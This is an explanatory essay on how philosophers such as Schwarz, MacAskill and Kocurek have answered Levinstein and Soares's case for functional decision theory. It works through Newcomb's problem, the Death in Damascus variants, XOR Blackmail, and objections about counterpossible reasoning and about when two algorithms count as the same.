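# How philosophers have answered Levinstein and Soares's case for functional decision theory

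## What did Levinstein and Soares argue?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on facts she does not know. Most decision theorists agree that she should list the possible states of the world, give each a probability, give each possible outcome a utility (a number for how good it is by her own lights), and pick the act with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probabilities of what the act would bring about. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probabilities the agent would have on learning that she had performed the act. The two theories usually recommend the same act. They differ when the choice correlates with some fact it does not cause, as in the standard example of a predictor who forecast the choice and arranged the situation according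 to the forecast.

Levinstein and Soares (2020) argued in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that both theories give wrong answers in cases of this kind, and proposed a third, functional decision theory (FDT). Benjamin Levinstein is a philosopher at the University of Illinois. Nate Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers had discussed a forerunner of FDT since 2009. The theory's second main source is *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), which defended the same view with partly different cases. The best-known critics responded mainly to that paper.

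### Newcomb's problem and the twin

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already predicted her choice, putting $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction was one-boxing and leaving it empty otherwise.

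An evidential reasoner notes that one-boxers find the million 99 times in 100, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 on average. Two-boxers find it once in 100, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. She takes one box. A causal reasoner notes that nothing she does now can change the contents. If p is her probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. She takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000, because the predictor had foreseen her choice.

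In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a psychological twin takes the place of the predictor. The agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. A causal reasoner defects because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. An evidential reasoner cooperates because her cooperation would be excellent evidence that the twin cooperates too.

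Levinstein and Soares also want the agent to cooperate, but for a different reason. They treat an agent as running a decision algorithm, a function from her beliefs, values and observations to an act. A function gives the same output for the same input wherever someone computes it, just as two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. The twin runs the agent's algorithm, or something very close to it. So the agent should reason that the twin would do whatever her algorithm output, whether that was "defect" or "cooperate". They call this link subjunctive dependence. It requires no signal between the rooms, and even a prediction made before the agent's birth can depend on her algorithm's output in this way.

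### The three formulas

Written out, the theories differ in one place only.

- EDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(o[a, s])
- CDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(Act = a)) · u(o[a, s])
- FDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(o[a, s])

The agent picks the act a with the highest expected utility, U(a). Σₛ means a sum over all states of the world s. P is the agent's credence function, which gives her degree of confidence in each proposition. The outcome of doing a in state s is o[a, s], and u gives the utility of that outcome.

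P(s | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of s given a, which is the agent's confidence in s supposing that she in fact does a. The sum therefore takes account of every correlation between act and state, whatever its origin.

The operator do( ) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Besides P, the agent has a graph G whose nodes are the relevant variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects. To apply do(Act = a), she sets the variable Act to a, updates the variables it affects directly or indirectly, and leaves the rest unchanged. In Newcomb's problem the act does not affect the prediction, so the probability that the box is full does not change.

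For FDT, the graph has arrows for logical influence as well as causal influence, and the agent sets a different node. This node, FDT(P, G), is a variable for the output of her own algorithm when it receives her credences P and her graph G. Her utilities and observations are also inputs, but the notation omits them because each case fixes them. The node influences both the act and the prediction. Setting it to "one-box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "two-box" makes it 99% likely to be empty. The expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box. Levinstein and Soares summarize the rule as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The theory still ranks acts. The agent asks what would follow if her existing algorithm gave a different output, rather than choosing a new algorithm.

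On the paper's account, a prediction can be accurate without depending on the agent's algorithm. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes, the agent has blue eyes, and she knows that the predictor looked only at eye colour. Then the prediction does not depend on her algorithm, and she should two-box. But a prediction can depend on her algorithm even if the predictor does not simulate her. Death, the predictor in the paper's main cases, may consult an appointment book, and if the agent thinks the book is reliable, its entry depends on her algorithm's output. Neither an eye-colour chart nor an appointment book need contain a copy of anyone's reasoning, so something other than copying must distinguish the two cases. The paper relies on the reader's sense of which predictions would have been different had the agent decided differently.

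### Death in Damascus and Death on Olympus

Since philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, Levinstein and Soares base their case against CDT on other examples, adapted from one by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In one, Death in Damascus, Death tells the agent he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She values her life at $1,000 and dies if she and Death are in the same city. Yesterday Death predicted where she would be. He cannot change his prediction and is never wrong.

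Carl, the paper's follower of CDT, cannot settle on a choice. If he begins 90% confident that he will stay, Death is probably in Damascus, so fleeing has an expected utility of 899 and staying 100. That makes him more likely to flee, which in turn makes Death more likely to be in Aleppo and staying look better. On an account of such deliberation by James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, Carl stops when the two options have equal expected utility, at a probability of 0.5005 for staying and 0.4995 for fleeing. Joyce holds that either act is then permissible, so Carl may pay a dollar to die in Aleppo. Fiona, who follows FDT, chooses her algorithm's output and treats Death's location as depending on it. She expects to die either way, and fleeing would also cost her a dollar, so she stays.

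A dollar is a small loss, and causal decision theorists disagree about what their theory implies in unstable cases. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius, for example, thinks it settles only what Carl should believe about his choice. A variant called Random Coin is a problem for some versions of CDT but perhaps not for others. Levinstein and Soares therefore devised Death on Olympus, a case in which every standard version has to give the same answer.

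In this case, the agent can stay in Damascus, travel free to Aleppo, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000. Dying on Olympus brings a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. After subtracting the $1,001, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

| Agent's choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
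| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Carl compares his options within each column of the table, because he cannot influence which column he is in. Going to Aleppo beats climbing by 1 if Death is in Aleppo, by 1,001 if Death is in Damascus, and by 500 if Death is on Olympus. Going to Damascus also beats climbing in all three columns. Climbing is therefore causally dominated, and its expected value is lower than that of going to either city, whatever probabilities Carl assigns to the columns. He goes to one of the cities, Death is there, and he gets 0.

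Fiona considers only the diagonal, where Death is wherever she goes. If her algorithm were to output "Aleppo" or "Damascus", Death would be in that city and her payoff would be 0. If it were to output "Olympus", Death would be on Olympus and her payoff would be 500, so she climbs. A follower of EDT also climbs, because climbing is good evidence that Death is on the mountain. But Levinstein and Soares think the EDT follower does so for the wrong reason, since she would act on the correlation even if nothing about her decision explained it.

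The example has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. One act does worse than some alternative whatever was predicted, but does best if the prediction is correct. Someone who takes two boxes because of dominance therefore has the same reason to stay off the mountain. The new case adds instability. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can be content with her choice, whereas Carl, having picked a city, always expects that the other one would have saved him. That is uncomfortable for CDT, though Fiona, on the mountain, would also have lived had she gone to either city while Death stayed where he was.

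Yudkowsky and Soares reply explicitly that this last point already assumes CDT's way of imagining alternatives. They argue that holding the prediction fixed while varying the act means imagining the agent's body doing something different while her decision function stays the same, like imagining a working calculator showing 3159 for 6288 + 1048. Each theory constructs hypothetical cases in its own way, so each has its own notion of dominance. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, causal decision theorists cannot use dominance to refute FDT. Likewise, a causally dominated option that pays well does not refute CDT unless one already finds the verdict on Olympus compelling.

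### XOR Blackmail

FDT and EDT agree in all the cases so far, but they disagree in XOR Blackmail, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised in 2015. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A truthful and accurate predictor finds out whether the house has termites, and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. She has received the letter, which explains all this, and must decide whether to pay.

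A follower of EDT pays because, given the letter, someone who pays certainly has no termites and loses $1,000, while someone who refuses certainly has them and loses $1,000,000. But paying has no effect on whether there are termites. Lewis called this sort of conduct "an irrational policy of managing the news".

Fiona notes that her algorithm's output affects whether the letter comes and does not affect whether the house has termites. If t is the proposition that it does, Levinstein and Soares calculate:

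- U(pay) = −1,001,000 · P(t) − 1,000 · P(not t)
- U(refuse) = −1,000,000 · P(t) − 0 · P(not t)

The difference is 1,000 · P(t) + 1,000 · P(not t). The two probabilities add up to 1, so paying costs $1,000 more however likely the termites are. This slightly overstates the payer's loss, because it includes a payment when she has termites, and with a perfect predictor she never gets a letter in that case. Counting only the letters she would receive, she loses an extra $1,000 · P(not t), which is more than zero unless termites are certain.

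Carl refuses as well, so the example counts against EDT alone. Levinstein and Soares use it to show that FDT differs from EDT. They prefer it to the older Smoking Lesion, in which a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Defenders of EDT answer that case with the tickle defence, which says that an agent who already feels her craving learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking. This defence fails in XOR Blackmail, where an agent who follows EDT pays even if she fully knows her own mind.

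The answer here depends on the graph having no arrow from the algorithm to the termites, and nobody would draw one. In other cases, such as Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, it is less clear which arrows to draw. The agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it, and she much prefers living among psychopaths to dying. Levinstein and Soares draw an arrow from the algorithm to psychopathy because, they argue, being a psychopath consists in being disposed to act in certain ways, and so Fiona does not press. They acknowledge that there are several ways to model the case and call theirs the most natural. In a note, they mention another model, in which psychopathy bypasses the agent's reasoning and partly controls her acts directly.

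### What the authors concede

The largest gap concerns the supposition at the centre of the third formula. An algorithm is a fixed function with only one possible output for a given input, so asking what would happen if it gave another is a counterpossible question, one that starts from an impossibility. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of a 2017 draft, called this "the main wrinkle" and compared it to the difficulty of saying what a world would be like in which the largest member of the set {1, 2, 3} was 2. Levinstein and Soares admit that no full theory of these conditionals exists, and that "a more worked out theory is necessary" for FDT to succeed, unless someone finds a formulation that avoids such conditionals.

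Levinstein and Soares also lack a theory of similarity between algorithms. FDT needs one because a predictor may run a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent's algorithm, and FDT should still treat the two outputs as varying together.

Levinstein and Soares argue that the verdicts are clear in the cases they discuss because, on any acceptable theory of dependence, if one copy of a function had a different output, the other copies would too. This covers an exact twin, or a Death who runs the agent's algorithm as a subroutine. It does not obviously cover the appointment book, or a Newcomb predictor who is right 99% of the time by unstated means. For those cases, they appeal to the dependence that the missing theory would have to explain.

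Levinstein and Soares also concede that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided for it to be decisive. They argue instead that the Death cases and XOR Blackmail support FDT, and that if FDT becomes generally accepted, one-boxing should be too. The abstract also became milder. In the workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) wrote that EDT and CDT "face fatal counterexamples"; the abstract on the journal's page omits the word "fatal".

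### Which critics answered which paper

In December 2018 the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz posted *On Functional Decision Theory*, an edited version of his referee report on the Yudkowsky and Soares paper, which a philosophy journal had rejected. He discusses that paper, not *Cheating Death in Damascus*. He opens with an ordinary blackmail threat (not XOR Blackmail), the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Only the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma appears in both papers.

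In September 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill published *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019). He also criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares, but mentions that he had read a revised version of Levinstein and Soares's paper. His first case, Bomb, again has open boxes.

Transparent boxes remove the agent's uncertainty. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, she can see the million. Taking both boxes would bring her $1,001,000 and taking one $1,000,000, so followers of CDT and EDT take both. Fiona leaves the $1,000 behind, because an agent whose algorithm output "two-box" on seeing a full box would probably never have seen one. Levinstein and Soares don't include this case, but their theory seems to imply the same verdict, which is the one critics find hardest to accept. In their calculation for XOR Blackmail, Fiona is holding the letter and still gives weight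 to states in which nobody sent it. There too she declines to reason only from what she has observed, so objections based on transparent boxes also apply to their theory, though not to any example they chose.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), the philosopher Alexander Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, responds to both papers by name. He grants FDT's verdicts in the standard cases for the sake of argument and sets aside the case with transparent boxes. He focuses on a gap that both papers acknowledge, the lack of a theory of counterpossibles, and argues that this gap is narrower than either side has supposed.

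## Are "a different output" and "the same algorithm" well defined?

To follow FDT, an agent needs to know what it means for a fixed algorithm to give a different output. She also needs to know which other people, machines or predictions run her algorithm, or one close enough to it. Levinstein and Soares left both matters to future work, and several critics doubt that anyone can settle them.

### Supposing something impossible

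A function's outputs are part of what makes it the function it is. If a function returns "one-box" for a certain input, then anything that returns "two-box" for that input is a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. Asking what would happen if a function returned a different output is therefore unlike most "what if" questions, which concern things that could have happened. Someone who caught her train, for example, could have missed it. All but one of the outputs that a deliberating agent considers are mathematically impossible, though she may notice nothing wrong because she does not yet know what her algorithm returns.

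Yudkowsky and Soares called the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false. But a mathematician exploring an open conjecture wants to know what is true, while an agent following FDT has to work out what else would be different if a particular falsehood were true, and it isn't obvious that this question has an answer. Soares had earlier raised this doubt himself in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), where he and Benja Fallenstein asked which laws of logic an algorithm would violate by returning something else, and how the violation would affect other algorithms. They added that it was "not clear that these questions are meaningful".

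Schwarz made the difficulty more specific. He was criticizing Yudkowsky and Soares, but his points apply to Levinstein and Soares, who also rely on counterpossibles.

He began with proofs by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives the existence of a larger prime. In such proofs, whatever follows from the supposition counts as what would be the case, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions work this way, the opaque box would be both empty and contain a million dollars if the algorithm were to return "two-box". Every act would have every payoff, so the agent could not rank the acts. MacAskill made a similar point about the "closest" world in which a sum comes out differently. Because the laws of physics rest on mathematics, he imagined that this world would have no atoms or electrons, and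 nothing of value.

Schwarz also worries about the agent's credences. Say she is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, and they entail that her algorithm returns "one-box". Probability theory requires her to be just as certain of what they entail. If she supposes that the algorithm returns "two-box" while staying certain of the axioms, she gives probability 1 to the axioms and 0 to one of their consequences. Her revised credences are then not probabilities, so a sum weighted by them is not an expected utility.

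This problem does not show up in the graph that Levinstein and Soares use. Its nodes are a few variables, such as the algorithm's output, the act and the prediction. Fixing one of them gives well-defined probabilities for the others, because arithmetic is not among the nodes. Someone still has to decide which arrows leave the algorithm's node, and the graph only records that decision.

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who commented on a draft of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, thought recent work had partly answered the worry about credences. Logical induction, a method for assigning credences to mathematical claims that nobody has yet settled, doesn't require an agent to be certain of everything its beliefs entail. But he wrote that it had so far produced only evidential conditionals, which are closer in spirit to EDT than to what FDT needs.

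Schwarz also asked what else about the function changes when the agent supposes that it returns a different output. If FDT returns B for one problem and B′ for another, and she supposes that it returns A for the first, can she assume that it still returns B′ for the second? If not, she will sometimes choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. Levinstein and Soares consider one input at a time, and their principle that all copies of a function vary together does not cover the function's outputs for other inputs.

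Yudkowsky and Soares claim that CDT also involves impossible suppositions, because it varies the act while holding the decision function fixed. Schwarz disagrees, arguing that a causal decision theorist who considers taking one box considers a situation in which her decision function returns "one-box", and that such situations are possible. Demski gave a different argument, that physical counterfactuals must be mathematical ones because physics is mathematics. He withdrew it after a reader objected that one can suppose a physical system to be in another state without supposing anything impossible.

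### Whichever algorithm the agent has

Schwarz describes the causal decision theorist as someone who thinks her decision function could have been different. He wonders why FDT could not take the same view and have the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Kocurek develops this idea and addresses both FDT papers.

His argument depends on an ambiguity familiar to philosophers of language. "The number of planets might have been nine" is true, because the solar system could have formed with one more planet, but "Eight might have been nine" is false. The phrase "the number of planets" refers to eight in the actual world and to other numbers in other possible worlds. "The agent's algorithm" is ambiguous in the same way. On the de re reading, it refers to the particular function that she actually has, which could not have returned anything else. On the de dicto reading, it refers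 to whichever algorithm she has in the world under discussion. In some possible worlds that algorithm returns "two-box", so on this reading the supposition is possible, and Schwarz's worries about impossible suppositions do not arise.

Kocurek thinks the second reading also suits people better, because most people don't know what their decision algorithm is. The impossible supposition matters only for an agent who satisfies a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness: even while supposing that her algorithm returns a different output, she remains certain that it is the function she actually has. Few people would meet this condition, but Kocurek suggests three possible exceptions: someone who has learned her algorithm through years of therapy or brain scans, a decision theorist convinced that she would follow her favourite theory whatever it recommended, and an artificial agent with access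 to its own source code.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares first write their formula with a variable called MyAlgorithm, which could take either reading. They then replace it with FDT itself, a fixed function, and they later rely on its being fixed when they discuss Joyce's case Murder Lesion, in which a brain lesion makes people readier to shoot a despot but also makes them miss. If the lesion influenced the node on which the agent intervenes, they say, FDT would give the same answer as CDT, which they consider bad. They rule this out because no lesion can change the value of a mathematical function. But a lesion can influence which algorithm a person has, so on Kocurek's reading they would need another defence.

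Kocurek checks his reading against Newcomb's problem, Smoking Lesion and Death in Damascus, and says that it gives the verdicts FDT's supporters want. In Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, he supposes that the predictor has some reliable indicator of how the agent's algorithm behaves. If the agent had had a different algorithm all along, the indicator would have been different, and so would the prediction. This supposition involves no impossibility, and the link between the algorithm and the prediction is arguably causal. Kocurek doesn't discuss the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, which is a harder test.

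Nobody has examined the twin, however. She and the agent have the same algorithm much as two strangers may have the same blood type. If one stranger had had a different blood type, the other's would not have changed. Likewise, if the agent had had a different algorithm, her twin's would apparently have stayed the same. If so, the twin's choice stays the same whatever the agent supposes about herself, and the agent defects because defecting pays $1,000 more.

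One could answer that the two algorithms have a common source, perhaps the same genes and upbringing, which would have been different if the agent's algorithm had been different. That may work for some twins. But Yudkowsky and Soares want the link to hold even between calculators that humans and aliens built independently on opposite sides of the universe. Levinstein and Soares want it to hold for predictions made before the agent was born.

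One could instead stipulate that the twin's algorithm changes whenever the agent's does. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a variant of FDT that asks "What if I made my decisions using a different decision function?" They rejected it because the agent would also have to imagine every predictor of her actual function predicting as if that function behaved like the new one, which is the same impossible supposition as before. Kocurek's version differs slightly, since his agent supposes only that her algorithm, whichever it is, returns a certain act, but it needs the same extra assumption to ensure that the twin acts as she does.

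### Agents who know their algorithm

On the other reading, the twin poses no problem, because both prisoners run the same function and a supposition about that function covers both. But the supposition is impossible. Kocurek argues that even this need not defeat the theory, because philosophers have several accounts of counterpossibles, which are conditionals with impossible antecedents. Some accounts add impossible worlds, and others add mathematical facts to causal graphs as nodes. He also answers Schwarz's worry about probabilities.

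Consider an intuitionist, a logician who does not accept "A or not-A" as a general law. Her credence in "A or not-A" may be less than 1, which seems to violate the axioms of probability. But it violates them only if her "or" and "not" mean what they mean in classical logic, the logic in which theorists state the axioms. Kocurek therefore uses two sets of symbols. The theorist's "and", "or" and "not" are ∩, ∪ and −, and the agent's are ∧, ∨ and ¬. Then:

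- P(A ∪ −A) = 1, as the axioms require.
- P(A ∨ ¬A) can be less than 1, because the agent may use these words differently.

The same method works for impossible suppositions. Let P* be the credences of an agent who supposes that A is both true and false. Then P*(A ∧ ¬A) = 1 in her vocabulary, but P*(A ∩ −A) = 0 in the theorist's, so the probability axioms still hold. On this approach, supposing something impossible means reinterpreting the words used to state it. The agent looks for combinations of an interpretation and a possible world that make her supposition true, and checks what else is true in them.

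That shows that the agent can have coherent credences, and it also keeps the supposition from implying everything. But it doesn't determine which interpretations she should use. Some would change her algorithm's output for only one problem and others for many at once, so Schwarz's question about the other outputs is still unanswered. Kocurek says that the context determines which interpretations are reasonable, and he grants that in a sense the problem "lingers". He suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which graphs yield the most utility. That would be useful, but it wouldn't explain what makes one graph correct.

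### Two calculators

Exact twins are the easy case for FDT. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog asked whether, if my function had returned a different output, the different function run by my brother or an almost exact copy of me would have done so too. He sees no possible basis for an answer. He also thinks that a predictor in Newcomb's problem would not normally run exactly the agent's algorithm, so FDT would give no advice there either. The objection applies directly to Levinstein and Soares, who admit that they have no theory of similarity between algorithms.

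MacAskill doubts that there is a fact even about whether two devices run exactly the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the first does not. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the calculators compute different functions. If it marks positive numbers in the foreign country, they compute the same function in different notation. The devices are physically the same in either case, so which algorithm each one runs depends on how people interpret its display. MacAskill thinks the same is true of a predictor's simulation of the agent. She should take one box if the simulation runs her algorithm and two if it does not, and whether it does depends on how someone interprets its outputs.

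Too many physical systems may also count as running the same algorithm. On most accounts of physical computation, a system runs many algorithms at once, because its states can be mapped onto computations in many ways. If part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm, the agent would have to suppose a different economy when supposing a different output.

MacAskill raised this objection against Yudkowsky and Soares, who use calculators as an illustration. It also applies to the journal paper, because it must be a fact that the "multiple instances of the same function" are instances of that function. Demski replied that he needs facts about which computation a system is running anyway, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. That reply will persuade only people who already think that minds are computations. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must not imply that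 every algorithm is running everywhere, and called this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a blog post of July 2026, replaces the question of whether two algorithms are the same with the question of whether the agent can find a usable translation between them. Two processes match if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives those of the other. The two calculators match because adding or removing a minus sign translates between them. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for processes that probably match her own decision-making, weighs each match by its probability, and departs from CDT only where relying on a match has a higher expected utility. She ignores the US economy because nobody has proposed a match with it that an agent could use. The post concedes that FDT as stated does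 not define when two algorithms are the same. A drawback of its replacement is that what an agent should do depends partly on how good she is at finding matches.

### Predictors who copy nothing

Many predictors would not run anything like the agent's algorithm. In MacAskill's example, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. With the usual sums of money, EDT recommends one box even if the predictor is only slightly more than 50.05% accurate. MacAskill thinks that FDT, on its most natural interpretation, treats the link between the prediction and the agent's choice as a mere correlation and recommends two boxes. If so, it recommends two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, though one-boxing was supposed to be a main reason for adopting it. Supporters could answer that the prediction does depend on the agent's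 algorithm, but MacAskill calls the theory a "promissory note" until they explain how.

Levinstein and Soares accept the first alternative for their eye-colour predictor. This does less damage to their argument than it would to Yudkowsky and Soares's, because Levinstein and Soares don't base theirs on Newcomb's problem. But they say Death's appointment book depends on the agent's algorithm, because Death's decision depends on that algorithm "regardless of the means he employs", provided that he is reliable. The eye-colour predictor is also reliable about blue-eyed people, so reliability alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

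In a note, they say that FDT needs "a more general theory" of when a prediction depends on the algorithm, and that the agent can partly tell from her conditional probabilities. This seems to work for eye colour, because once she knows that her eyes are blue and that the predictor looked at nothing else, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. But a follower of EDT would also take both boxes for the same reason, so the example does not show how FDT distinguishes among correlations that EDT would act on.

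Suppose instead that she has never learned the colour of her eyes, and that people with brown eyes mostly take one box. Her choice is now evidence about the prediction, and Levinstein and Soares would presumably still want her to take both boxes. She might notice that the correlation between choice and prediction disappears among people with the same eye colour. However, if a predictor uses brain scans, the correlation also disappears among people with the same scan, because they all get the same prediction. To treat the two predictors differently, she must already believe that the scan depends on her algorithm and that her eye colour does not. Levinstein and Soares give verdicts on the clear cases but don't state a rule that produces them.

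In a comment on MacAskill's essay, a MIRI employee who had edited their paper suggested taking one box if the predictor uses features that you can control by deciding to take one box, and taking two if it uses features such as nationality. This rule sorts the examples correctly, but "control" here means much the same as "dependence". The employee acknowledged that all the difficulty is in getting from a description of the problem to the graph.

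Demski thought dependence might come in degrees. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the agent chooses as she does because she read it too. If she chose differently, those 10% might also choose differently, but they would probably be too few to change the prediction. He also admitted that FDT seems to recommend taking two boxes more often than its supporters would like.

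A causal decision theorist can make a similar distinction without supposing anything impossible. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that a predictor who only recorded how people in various categories had chosen could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. Neal would take both boxes against such a predictor. But he thinks nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the participant cannot tell whether she is the person or the simulation, and since the simulation's choice determines what goes into the box, CDT also recommends taking one. If Neal is right, even Death could compile a nearly perfect appointment book only by simulating the reasoning of the people in it.

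### Where a cause becomes a predictor

MacAskill also objects to how suddenly FDT's advice changes. Suppose a physical condition, like the lesion in Smoking Lesion, both inclines people to take one box and puts money in that box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that another agent sees the condition and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that FDT's supporters would switch to one box, and he finds it arbitrary that adding an agent should matter. But Levinstein and Soares would still take both boxes, because an agent who fills the box according to a physical condition is just like their eye-colour predictor, against whom they take both.

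His other version does apply to them. It uses a series of cases in which the condition gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent making predictions. FDT recommends taking two boxes at the start of the series and one box at the end, so somewhere in between a tiny physical change must reverse the recommendation.

Demski answered that every theory has switches of this kind. A follower of expected utility theory changes her choice when one option's value rises from just below the other's to just above it. A follower of CDT who is unsure which of two causal structures she faces also switches at some exact level of confidence. But in these examples the options are almost equally good at the point where the advice changes, which need not be true in MacAskill's series. If dependence is all or nothing and the predictor is 99% accurate, two-boxing is better by $1,000 just before the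 switch, and one-boxing is better by $979,000 just after it.

Levinstein and Soares can remove this jump, because the general form of their equation lets the agent divide her confidence among several graphs. Let q be her confidence that the prediction depends on her algorithm. One-boxing is then better if 979,000q is greater than 1,000(1 − q), that is, when q is above about 0.1%. As q rises through that value, her preference changes gradually from one option to the other. But MacAskill's objection is that there may be no fact about whether the prediction depends on her algorithm, and so nothing for q to measure her confidence in. A theory on which dependence came in degrees would also remove the jump, but nobody has supplied one.

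Demski's broader reply is that CDT, like FDT, takes its structure of dependence as given. A causal decision theorist starts from a graph of causes and does not derive it from her theory. Demski even suggests that a robot facing an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than to work out that the two run on separate computers. His comparison of CDT and FDT is fair as far as their definitions go. But Kocurek points out that causal structure has a practical advantage, because researchers have methods for discovering it and none for discovering which mathematical facts would change along with others.

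Demski acknowledged that defining logical counterfactuals remains a "grave difficulty", and said it would seem damning to him if another approach could avoid it. He doubted that any could, because even a follower of EDT may be able to prove in advance what she will do, and must then make sense of the alternatives.

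## Are the test cases described fairly, and does FDT do better in them?

Even with a complete theory of counterpossibles, FDT would need examples in which it gives better advice than its rivals. Its supporters and critics disagree about what the theories recommend in the usual examples and about what it means to do well in them.

### Random Coin

*Cheating Death in Damascus* takes Random Coin from "Dicing with Death", a 2014 paper by Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT. As in Death in Damascus, Death has already predicted where the agent will be, but travel to Aleppo is now free. For $1 she can also buy a coin and flip it to choose her city. Death can predict whether she buys the coin but not how it lands. She will die if she picks a city herself, but has an even chance of surviving if she buys the coin.

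CDT seems to recommend that she keep her dollar. Let p be her probability that Death is in Damascus. Going to Aleppo is then worth 1,000p and staying is worth 1,000(1 − p). These add up to 1,000, so at least one is worth 500 or more. The coin is worth their average minus the dollar it costs, or 499, so one of the cities looks better than the coin whatever p is. Fiona reasons that if her algorithm's output were either city, Death would be there and she would get 0, so she buys the coin. A follower of EDT buys it too.

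Schwarz replied to Ahmed in 2017, in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. His reply applies equally to Levinstein and Soares, who use the same case. He argues that the calculation stops too early. As in Death in Damascus, deliberation leaves the agent undecided, so something other than reasoning has to break the tie. How well she does depends on whether Death can foresee the tie-break, the coin toss, or both. With Levinstein and Soares's sums of money, the average payoffs appear to be:

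| What Death can predict | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 500 | 499 |
| The coin toss only | 500 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 499 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows and worse in the third, but the third is the case Levinstein and Soares describe. They stipulate that Death can foresee any randomizing the agent does in her head, since otherwise he would not be a nearly perfect predictor.

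Even here, Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends staying undecided. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, the agent compares each option with her present state of indecision. While she is undecided between the cities, she expects to die, so the coin and both cities look better than indecision. But once she is sure she will buy the coin, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo offers the same even chance of surviving without the fee. Neither indecision nor any choice is stable. Schwarz admits that this is "a little awkward". He suggests that CDT may give no recommendation here, or may need a further rule for ranking unstable states. If that rule ranks them by expected utility, buying the coin ranks highest.

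Schwarz's further rule would produce a version of CDT on which the agent buys the coin. Levinstein and Soares allow for such versions, and treat Random Coin as an objection only to accounts like Joyce's and Arntzenius's.

*On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation by Lu (2018), lists the 2017 version of Levinstein and Soares's paper among the works that accept Ahmed's conclusion, and questions whether Ahmed's case is coherent. Lu doubts that Death could predict how the agent breaks the tie. Death can't extrapolate from her past, because he has no record of her in such a situation, and if he simulates her deliberation, he gets only as far as an even split between the cities. However, a more detailed simulation could include whatever breaks the tie. Levinstein and Soares need only suppose that this process looks random to the agent but not to Death.

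Lu also asks why she should pay for a coin when she could flip one of her own. Flipping her own would work unless the case also stipulates that Death can foresee how it lands.

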